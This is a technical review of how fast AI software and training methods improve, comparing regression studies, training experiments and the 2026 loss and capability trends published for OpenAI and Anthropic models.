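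Both models come from one company, so differences between developers don't bias the comparison. But the comparison is at GPT-3's scale, about a thousandth of the compute of the largest runs of 2025. At that scale, some of the gain may come from distillation. Some of gpt-oss-20b's lead may also come from longer answers, because it is a reasoning model.

### Average progress and record progress in the same data

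The most informative comparison of the two measures is in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, because both come from the same 809 models. The models came out between October 2022 and March 2025, and the sample leaves out reasoning models. The main regression is

ln(s / (1 − s)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(F) + δ(period) + ν(developer) + ε.

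Here s is the score on MMLU-Pro after a correction for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. The term δ measures how much models improved from one period to the next at the same compute. The term ν represents lasting differences between developers, which the 2024 study left out, and ε is the residual for each model.

A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.789. Shared progress raised them by 0.692 between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025). That gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5.

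Mertens and colleagues also tracked the least compute with which any model scored 15%. Among major developers, this minimum fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With smaller developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

The totals cover different time spans, so they need converting into yearly rates. The midpoints of the first and last periods are 19.5 months apart. The first model to score 15% appeared in January 2023, about 26 months before the sample ends.

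| What changed | Total | Time span | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared progress at a given amount of compute | 7.5× | 19.5 months | 3.5× |
| Least compute for a score of 15%, major developers | 50× | 26 months | 6× |
| Least compute for a score of 15%, all developers | about 8,000× | 26 months | 63× |

The last two rates are minimums, because the cheapest model may have come out well before the sample ended. If those falls took only 19.5 months, the rates would be 11× and about 250× a year.

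The main regression uses one slope for all models, so it gives 7.5× on both measures for a typical model. The larger falls come from comparing the first model to reach a score with the cheapest one so far.

In the regression, shared progress contributed a factor of 7.5 to the 50-fold fall in compute. The switch from Google to Nvidia, whose models get higher scores from the same compute throughout the sample, contributed another factor of about 10. Together these would have reduced the compute by about 75×, but the fall was smaller because Minitron 4B also scored slightly higher than Flan-UL2. So the larger part of the fall came from a difference between two companies, which is weak evidence of how fast either of them improved.

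Distillation probably accounts for much of that difference. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by pruning a 15-billion-parameter model, then training the smaller network to imitate it. A total of 10^21.4 FLOP is enough to train 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, which would cover that retraining but not the original model's training.

Record lows in compute also fall when more models come out, even if methods don't improve. Among models from the same major developer, the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as the 10th, after correcting for the release period. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with this spread, the best of 10 models would be about 9 times as efficient as a typical one, and the best of 100 would be about 38 times as efficient. Releasing ten times as many models would therefore lower the record about fourfold.

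Including small developers strengthens this effect because it adds hundreds of models, many of them small. Part of the 8,000-fold fall may also have occurred only because nobody had tried training such small models in early 2023, so none could set a record then.

The record is still the right number for estimating how little compute others would need to reproduce an old capability, if they can copy the method. But a record that depends on luck or on tuning a model for one test would not transfer to other tasks or larger runs.

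### How firm is the 7.5-fold gain?

All of the shared gain came between the first period and the middle one, October 2023 to June 2024. The regression puts the middle period at 0.702 log-odds above the first and the last period at 0.692 above it. Software therefore improved nearly 8× in less than a year and then not at all, so the average of 3.5× a year is too low for the first part of the sample and too high for the rest.

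The result also varies between groups of models. Applying the same conversion to the coefficients that Mertens and colleagues report for 122 models from major developers gives a shared gain of 2.2×, and the underlying effect isn't statistically significant. The gain is 1.7×, also not significant, for the half of those models with less training compute, and about 51×, or 11× a year, for the half with more.

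The 51× figure may mean that gains grow with scale. Larger models improved more in log-odds, by 0.80 versus 0.26 for smaller ones. But much of the difference between the multiples comes from converting log-odds into a multiple, because the slope among larger models was less than half as steep. Each half has only 61 models, so the gains and slopes are very uncertain.

An appendix tests for a change of slope directly by letting β differ between periods. The slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the increase was smaller than its standard error. If the estimated increase were accurate, the converted gain would triple with every hundredfold increase in compute. The test is too weak to confirm or rule out scale dependence.

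Errors in the compute figures may also matter. The study puts GPT-4.5, its top model, at 10^27.6 FLOP, based on a website's estimates of model size and training data. That is about ten times other estimates for the largest training runs of 2025. At a tenth of that compute, scaling would explain 2.1 log-odds of GPT-4.5's 2.5 log-odds lead over Llama 2 70B, instead of 2.9, which is more than the whole lead. Compute would still be the largest contributor, but software could explain more of the gain.

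A version of the analysis without that website's estimates has a similar problem. Its top model is DeepSeek V3, at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a later model with nearly the same design. The study estimates compute by multiplying parameters by tokens, and it seems to have counted all of DeepSeek V3's parameters instead of the small share that processes each token. Overstating the compute of recent models makes their software look worse than it is.

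*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* offers a check based on the best models at each amount of compute instead of the average. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated the score that 98% of models at each level of pretraining compute do not exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and measured what share of models from the next period exceeded it. If software raises the best attainable score at fixed compute, that share should be well above 2%.

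On MMLU-Pro and three other tests of knowledge and reasoning, the share stayed within two percentage points of the expected level from mid-2024 to March 2025. This is consistent with Mertens and colleagues, who found no shared progress late in their sample. However, both studies draw heavily on the same public leaderboard, so they don't confirm each other independently. Many of the leaderboard's entries are also fine-tuned versions of older base models, which can hide progress in the few models trained from scratch.

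The results were different on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition mathematics problems. More new models exceeded the old boundary than expected, especially in the earliest comparison. Mertens and colleagues also found a larger shared gain on this test, 11× (about 4.4× a year) instead of 7.5×.

Zhang and colleagues found a possible reason. Before any further training, base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5. Better training after pretraining can therefore add many points in mathematics at the same pretraining compute, but few on tests that depend mostly on stored knowledge.

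## Training experiments with old and new methods

Statistical studies have to use whatever models companies have released. In an experiment, a researcher can train models of several sizes on the same text, using old and new methods, and plot loss against compute for each set of methods. The two curves give both measures of software progress at every scale the experiment covers, and differences between companies can't distort the result. But training runs are expensive, so academic researchers can usually afford only small ones.

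In an early comparison of this kind, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7× a year. They used only this one target, so their result couldn't show whether the compute needed for harder targets fell at the same rate.

### Reversing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on language models. They began with ablations, in which a researcher removes or reverses one component and measures how much worse the model trains. They used a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

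| Improvement | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| Normalising values before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.87× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

These gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer by reversing four improvements at once. Multiplying the separate estimates predicted that the modern version would be 3.4× as efficient, but the fitted curves put it at only 1.33×. The researchers' explanation is that old components work better with each other than with new ones. The exact shortfall is uncertain, since individual training curves give 2.7× instead of 1.33×, but multiplying the gains reported in separate papers probably overestimates software progress.

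### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 11 million. The curves for the modern and retro Transformers were almost parallel, but the LSTM's curve was flatter. The modern Transformer was 6.3× as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Its advantage grew about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute.

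They extended these curves to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they took as the compute frontier of 2025, and got a total gain over the LSTM of 21,400×. It has three parts:

- The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer contributes 846×.
- Better balance between model size and data contributes nearly 10×. An influential 2020 scaling law had led developers to build models that were too large for their training data, and DeepMind corrected this in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published scaling laws and did not measure it in training runs.
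- Everything else contributes about 2.6×, including an assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts.

The first two innovations account for 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. At the 2023 frontier of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the total gain is 6,930×, or 2.23× a year since 2012. A later revision of the paper raises the small-scale gains slightly, to 7.9× and 29×, but lowers the 2023 total to 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. Estimates from its sensitivity checks range from 485× to 35,860×.

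The range is so wide because the extrapolation is long. Epoch AI points out that the Transformer runs stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10¹⁷, so the curves had to be extended by at least five powers of ten. Even the 26× figure seems to rely on some extrapolation. If the Transformer used 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, an LSTM would have needed about 8 × 10¹⁷ to match it, more than any LSTM run used. The compute figure used for the 2025 frontier is also low, because it follows a trend across many notable models, and the largest runs of 2025 used over a thousand times more.

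Results from 2017 offer a rough check on Gundlach and colleagues' curves. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses figures from the original Transformer paper, which compared translation systems. A Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as a rival that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, and a larger one roughly matched a rival that used about 50 times its compute. The curves imply a gain of 91× for 2017, which is above this range of 20× to 50×, but not far above it. The comparison is loose because the rivals weren't all LSTMs.

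Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have had a steeper curve. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens. Part of the Transformer's advantage comes from using long contexts, so the short passages may have understated that advantage.

### The same methods at constant compute

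Forethought calculated from the paper's original figures that the 21,400× gain would have been 155× if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7 over the eight years from 2017 to 2025. The other rows of this table apply the same calculation to the two small-scale results.

| Compute used by the modern Transformer | Gain over the LSTM | Yearly rate, 2017–2025 | Doubling time |
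|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6.3× | 1.3× | 36 months |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 26× | 1.5× | 20 months |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155× | 1.9× | 13 months |
| 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 21,400× | 3.5× | 7 months |

The first two rows leave out mixture-of-experts, which would double their gains. As in the hypothetical example of the steeper recipe, the same discoveries give a slow rate of progress for an easy target and a fast rate at the frontier.

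The 155× figure is an extrapolation. In their discussion, Gundlach and colleagues give a gain of only 20× at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with the 26× they give at lower compute. Forethought's figure fits the measured points better.

The yearly rates also depend on the starting date. Nearly all the gain comes from a switch around 2017, so a period starting in 2012 includes five years in which these experiments show no progress. This is the main reason the table's 3.5× is higher than the paper's 2.23×.

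Forethought notes that even the 13-month doubling time is almost entirely due to the Transformer. The remaining improvements, worth about 2.6×, would double efficiency only once in six years. Tadepalli uses these improvements alone, at about 9% a year, as one estimate of efficiency progress if compute stops growing. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes adds a rough allowance for methods the experiments left out and guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, total less than 10×, or about 30% a year.

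A different estimate of the gain from mixture-of-experts could change that total. Gundlach and colleagues took a 2× gain from earlier papers because they considered the method hard to test in tiny models. Forethought cites later studies in which the gain grows with compute, but their estimates differ, with one giving 7× at 10²² FLOP and another 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the 2023 total from 6,930× to about 24,000×.

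### Data against model recipes

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same kind of web text, so their experiments don't measure the effect of better data. Patel and Han varied both the model recipe and the training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public text collection, from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

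Loss on a fixed text can't rank models trained on different data, because models whose training data resembles that text get a lower loss. Patel and Han therefore scored their models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. These scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points. The gains mentioned earlier, 12.0× from data and 3.7× from model recipes, are for runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

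The two factors multiply if new data helps old and new recipes equally. Patel and Han found that this mostly holds, since adding a fixed number of points for the data and a fixed number for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, adding points is equivalent to multiplying compute factors, and the combined gain is about 44× over six years.

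| Source of gain | Total, 2019–2025 | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0× | 1.5× |
| Model recipes | 3.7× | 1.2× |
| Both, if the factors multiply | 44× | 1.9× |

The combined rate is a doubling every 13 months, the same as Forethought's figure at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The match is a coincidence, because Forethought's figure comes mainly from replacing the LSTM, while all of Patel and Han's recipes already use Transformers.

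The 12.0× for data is much higher than the 3× that Gundlach and colleagues took from other studies. One large comparison reported a 10× gain for its own new data set, but most common web collections in it were within 3× of each other. The starting data set, OpenWebText, probably explains some of the difference. It held only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Developers of later collections drew on the whole web and trained classifiers to pick the text most likely to improve a model. The choice of test also matters, because text selected to teach knowledge and reasoning can raise benchmark scores more than it lowers the loss on ordinary web pages.

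Byrnes describes nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2's score on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat seven years later cost $73, a 600-fold fall. Byrnes suggests that this fall might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from better use of the chips, 5× from learning algorithms and 8× from data. The last two would together reduce training compute by 40×, or 1.7× a year. The split is a guess, but it also attributes more of the progress to data than to learning algorithms.

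Patel and Han warn that the balance may differ in large models. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb more text of lower quality. Model recipes may also matter more at scale than 3.7× suggests, because much of the research behind them aimed to keep large runs stable and fit them into memory. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't measure the benefit of making a run of 10²⁶ FLOP possible.

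### A test of "compute-independent" methods

Sanderson and colleagues divide advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. To test this division, they trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters based on GPT-2. For most methods, they measured the gain by how many training steps the model needed to match the baseline's final loss.

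| Method | Sanderson and colleagues' category | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

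Sanderson and colleagues see these results as support for their categories. But the combined gain from the supposedly independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Measured as a drop in loss, the same gain grew from 0.14 in the smaller model to 0.26 in the larger one. The two measures can move in opposite directions if the larger baseline was still improving quickly when training stopped, because each extra step lowered its loss more. They did stop training early, at 50,000 steps, while a full run takes about 600,000.

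Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The paper's formula gives a gain of at least 1× to any method that ends with a lower loss than the baseline. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the baseline, yet its listed gain is 0.96×.

The bigger problem is that the experiments tested so few methods. The paper argues that the most important advances depend on compute, and its main examples are the Transformer and mixture-of-experts, but the experiments tested neither. Multi-query attention is a poor substitute because its main purpose is to save memory when people use a model, so its effect on training loss is a weak measure of its value. The experiments also used only two model sizes, which differ by a factor of about two, and that isn't enough to establish a trend.

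A gain that grows with scale can still be visible in small runs. The original Transformer runs used about 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, and the Transformer's advantage was already large.

### Larger experiments in 2026

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) tested at a larger scale whether changes in model design can alter the slope of the scaling curve. The researchers compared a standard Transformer with several variants, including one that gains layers partway through training. They tuned each design separately, which reduces the risk that a poorly tuned baseline creates a false difference in slope.

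The growing model was 1.55× as efficient as the standard one at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8× at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Chen and colleagues project 2.7× at 10²⁵ FLOP. They tested their extrapolation by training a 7.4-billion-parameter model on eight times the compute of the largest run used to fit the curve, and its loss matched the prediction. This is good evidence for extrapolating across about one order of magnitude of compute, but not across five.

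These results are evidence that scale dependence isn't limited to tiny models, but the effect is much weaker than in the LSTM comparison. The growing model's advantage rises by about 15% with each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose by about 160%. Many improvements don't change the slope. For example, Chen and colleagues cite work on Muon, a newer optimiser that is about 1.4× as compute-efficient as AdamW at every scale if researchers adjust its settings correctly as models grow.

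In the same study, the catch-up figure is much larger than the gain measured in a controlled comparison. The 7.4-billion-parameter model matches a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on CORE with about 20× less compute, but the new design accounts for only 1.8× of that reduction. The remaining 11× must come from other changes since 2020, including better data.

AI developers routinely run similar experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "ladder" of increasingly large models on which one team tests every change to its pretraining recipe. The team accepts a change if it reliably saves compute at each size without making training unstable or lowering other test scores. The small runs also imitate the data limits of the final run, which repeats some text many times, because an improvement that needs fresh text might not carry over to it. A company could measure both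 kinds of progress directly, up to the largest size it tested, by rerunning its complete recipe from a year earlier on such a ladder.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model of fixed size to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, provides public but more limited data. Gundlach recommends it as a data source in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* because every record is fully documented. But a contest with one model size and one target can't reveal gains that depend on scale, and Gundlach warns that participants tailor their methods to the benchmark.

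### Improvements after pretraining

All of these experiments cover only pretraining, so they leave out the methods that turned base models into reasoning models. Epoch AI lists an estimate that those methods improved early reasoning models' scores on science and mathematics benchmarks as much as roughly 10× more training compute would have. That gain is nearly three times what Patel and Han attribute to six years of improvements in model recipes, although reasoning models also cost more to use.

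Small retraining experiments may be a poor way to measure such gains. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so it can teach little to a model that almost never finds one. Forethought cites studies in which small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, and it considers it likely but unproven that the gains depend strongly on scale. If they do, a method that greatly improves a large model could show almost no benefit in an experiment with a tiny one.

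## Loss and capability trends at the frontier

Small experiments fall far below the scale at which companies train their best models. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures showing how the pretraining loss of their frontier models had fallen over time. Like the rise in the ECI, these trends reflect both better software and larger training runs.

### The two loss series

Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of its own code held out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

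These differences are easier to picture as probabilities. If the logarithms are natural, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the fragment that actually came next a probability of 37%, as a geometric average. The figure is 40% for GPT-4, 47% at a loss of 0.76 and 50% at 0.69.

METR's Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the series, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

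Progress along the slow line was also uneven. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, nearly four years' worth at 0.022 a year, and then stalled. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. The larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, but steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. Progress in 2026 therefore looks fast partly because it is being compared with a period when OpenAI's pretraining barely improved. Loss fell by an average of at least 0.04 a year from GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76, which existed by November 2026 at the latest.

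Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into fragments, when it introduced GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the series may not correct for this. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so if the new tokenizer produces longer ones and the series doesn't correct for it, the later models would look worse than they are. That could hide progress in 2024, but it wouldn't explain a faster fall in 2026. The sample of code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

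Another objection is that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. Patel and Han avoided loss in their experiments for a similar reason. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training cutoffs. Losses on the three correlated strongly, which makes the objection less worrying, though Ivanov couldn't test OpenAI's models or private code.

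Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so the curves don't show which has the better base models.

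### The capability trend since 2024

Growth in capability scores sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning coding tasks. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checked how well they predicted later models' results, mainly over the following six months.

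On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the exact shape of the acceleration is uncertain. The acceleration may also be narrower than the ECI suggests, because these three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

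WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

Ivanov cites an Epoch AI estimate that frontier models improve by 16.6 ECI points a year. This figure includes gains from growth in compute, which must be removed to estimate software progress.

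### Subtracting the growth of compute

If the scaling curve is a straight line with slope k, the part of the yearly gain due to software is

software gain = total gain − k · log₁₀(yearly growth factor of compute).

Ho and colleagues published an average slope from three generations of Llama models, but on the original scale of their benchmark study. GPT-4 and GPT-5 allow a rough conversion to ECI points because they are 1.05 units apart on that scale. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI, and GPT-4 was probably close to GPT-4o, which scores 127. One original unit is then about 22 ECI points, so the average Llama slope is about 8.5 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute.

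Pilz and colleagues cite compute growth of 4× a year. At that rate, larger training runs account for 8.5 × 0.60, or 5.1, of the 16.6 points, which leaves 11.5 points for software. The old methods would have needed about 22 times more compute to gain those 11.5 points (10^(11.5/8.5)).

The next table repeats the calculation with other slopes. The first three come from Ho and colleagues' Llama estimates, and the last is hypothetical.

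| Slope used | k, points per tenfold compute | Gain from compute | Gain from software | Software gain as a compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 6 | 3.6 | 13.0 | about 150× |
| Average of three generations | 8.5 | 5.1 | 11.5 | 22× |
| LLaMA 2 | 10 | 6.0 | 10.6 | 11× |
| Hypothetical steeper curve | 15 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 3× |

Software's share of the gain varies by less than a factor of two when measured in points, but about fiftyfold when expressed as a compute factor. Ho and colleagues' data had the same weakness, though the faster total trend makes it worse here.

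The software estimate also depends on how fast compute grows. If frontier compute grew 10× a year instead of 4×, software would account for 8.1 points at the average slope, equivalent to 9× more compute.

Subtracting compute's contribution also exaggerates any change in the total trend. Suppose the ECI frontier used to rise by 8.3 points a year, half of today's rate, and compute grew 4× a year throughout. Software's contribution would then have more than tripled, from 3.2 points a year to 11.5, although the total only doubled. Expressed as compute growth, it would have risen from 2.4× a year to 22×. Larger training runs are unlikely to explain the whole acceleration, because compute would have had to start growing nearly 40× a year.

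But the remainder includes gains from longer answers as well as from better methods. Also, the Llama slopes are for models without reasoning training, and nobody has shown that they apply to today's frontier models.

Scaling up reinforcement learning can also make the formula overstate software progress. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and raises its reinforcement learning compute from 1 unit to 100. Total training compute about doubles, so the formula attributes only 2.5 points of the gain to compute and the rest to software, even though some of the rest came from the hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. An increase that large is hard to repeat. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suspects that reinforcement learning already takes up so much of training compute that its share may not be able to double again.

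### Why the loss series can't be divided the same way

Loss also falls as a power law in compute, a standard finding described in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026). A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so over a small range, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by roughly the same amount. Someone who knew that amount and the compute used for each OpenAI model could subtract the effect of compute from the change in loss between models.

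Without those figures, a fall of 0.156 a year fits almost any rate of software progress. Here are some invented values:

| Fall in loss from ten times more compute | Yearly growth of compute | Software gain as a compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4× | about 330× |
| 0.05 | 100× | 13× |
| 0.10 | 4× | 9× |
| 0.10 | 36× | 1× (no software progress) |

An industry-wide growth rate can't replace a company's own compute figures, because one company's training runs don't follow the industry's schedule. Suppose a company kept its pretraining compute flat for two years and caught up with a trend of 4× a year in the third. Its compute would grow 64-fold that year. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 0.10, loss would fall by 0.18 without any new ideas, which is more than the yearly fall in OpenAI's series.

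Companies have the data to make better estimates. Davidson (2026) sets out two calculations with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In one, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, it calculates that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is about 3.3×. Davidson guesses that rumours of 10× yearly efficiency gains come from calculations of this kind.

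For the other calculation, the company trains a smaller model with its 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5×. This is the true fixed-compute measure because it excludes any advantage the new methods gained from the larger budget. Davidson wants AI companies to publish these data. Without them, a loss curve shows how much a company's base models have improved, but not what caused the improvement.

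### Explanations for the break in 2026

One possibility is that research itself got faster, because companies hired more people and AI systems took over more of the work. The best evidence comes from METR, which had access to confidential company data and published a chart of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores had begun to rise much faster, at about 29 points a year. METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

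In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that extra research labour has already made progress about twice as fast, but thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as it did with reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. Hiring may also have contributed. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned it, and one considered it the biggest factor.

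Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration depend on how one draws the trend lines. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a one-off jump at the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new trend ten weeks later gave 1.69 times. dprkay tentatively thinks progress is now about twice as fast as before, but was only about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026. Because the error bars are wide, dprkay doesn't rule out noise. Part of the rise among the smaller Opus models could also come from distillation, since Anthropic can now train them on outputs from Mythos.

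Faster research is a weaker explanation for the break in OpenAI's loss series. A new pretraining idea only shows up in a model after a long training run, and dprkay guesses that this takes three to six months longer than for an idea about later stages of training. The models that broke the trend around February 2026 must therefore be based largely on research from 2025, when AI systems were less useful. OpenAI also seems to expect the largest effect to come later. According to overfeed.news, it says that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

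gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation and considers it a mistake that METR left it out. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also built up more compute than its earlier pretraining runs had used. Once it solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated ideas and then scale up in several steps. By gw's estimate, five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2, long enough for a major training run of three to four months.

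gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, and it fits the data well. The break comes after a long plateau, and it is fainter at Anthropic, whose loss had no comparable plateau. If faster research were the main cause, one would expect a similar break at both companies. But Anthropic's loss does seem to have fallen somewhat faster in 2026, so a common cause may have contributed. The two explanations also predict different things. A backlog runs out, so in gw's account the fall should slow down once OpenAI has caught up, whereas faster research should keep it going.

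Even if gw is right, an unknown share of the break is software progress. The ideas that OpenAI applied in 2026 were real improvements, but a yearly rate should spread them over the years in which researchers developed them. The compute added at the same time doesn't count as software progress.

A third explanation concerns capability scores. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, separates the ECI trend by company. According to the thread, the frontier's slope doubled in 2024 because the slope doubled for OpenAI, whose models then led the frontier. Anthropic's slope didn't change in 2024 but doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic later took the lead.

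So each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, and the frontier is not advancing four times as fast as it did before 2024. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, Anthropic's acceleration can be explained without AI systems doing research. The data for each company are sparse, though, and similar slopes don't prove a common cause.

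Reinforcement learning can't explain the break in OpenAI's loss series, since it doesn't change a base model's loss. gw and nostalgebraist could both be right, because they are explaining different breaks.

### Gains that loss leaves out

OpenAI's loss was nearly flat while its capability scores were speeding up. Its loss began to fall quickly in early 2026, but Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index sped up again at that point. METR found this puzzling because a base model's loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence.

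In a note published on 5 December 2026, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that this may be because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores even if the base model's loss hardly changes. The balance between base-model loss and skill at using tokens has varied over time among OpenAI's models, and both indices let models use tokens flexibly.

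This would be consistent with OpenAI's gains coming mostly from better reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026. An index that combines both kinds of progress could then rise steadily throughout. The note presents a hypothesis and had less internal review than METR's full reports. One test would be to limit every model to the same small number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, the scores should then show a break in 2026.

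The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is the clearest example of progress that loss doesn't capture. Lorica attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. At the average Llama slope, the same gain would take about 390 times more training compute. According to Techkoll, Kaplan also reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability with almost no change in loss.

Ivanov measured how common such gains are among open-weight models. The sample contains 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov calculated the loss of each base model, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted the equation

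ECI = a − b · loss + c · release date.

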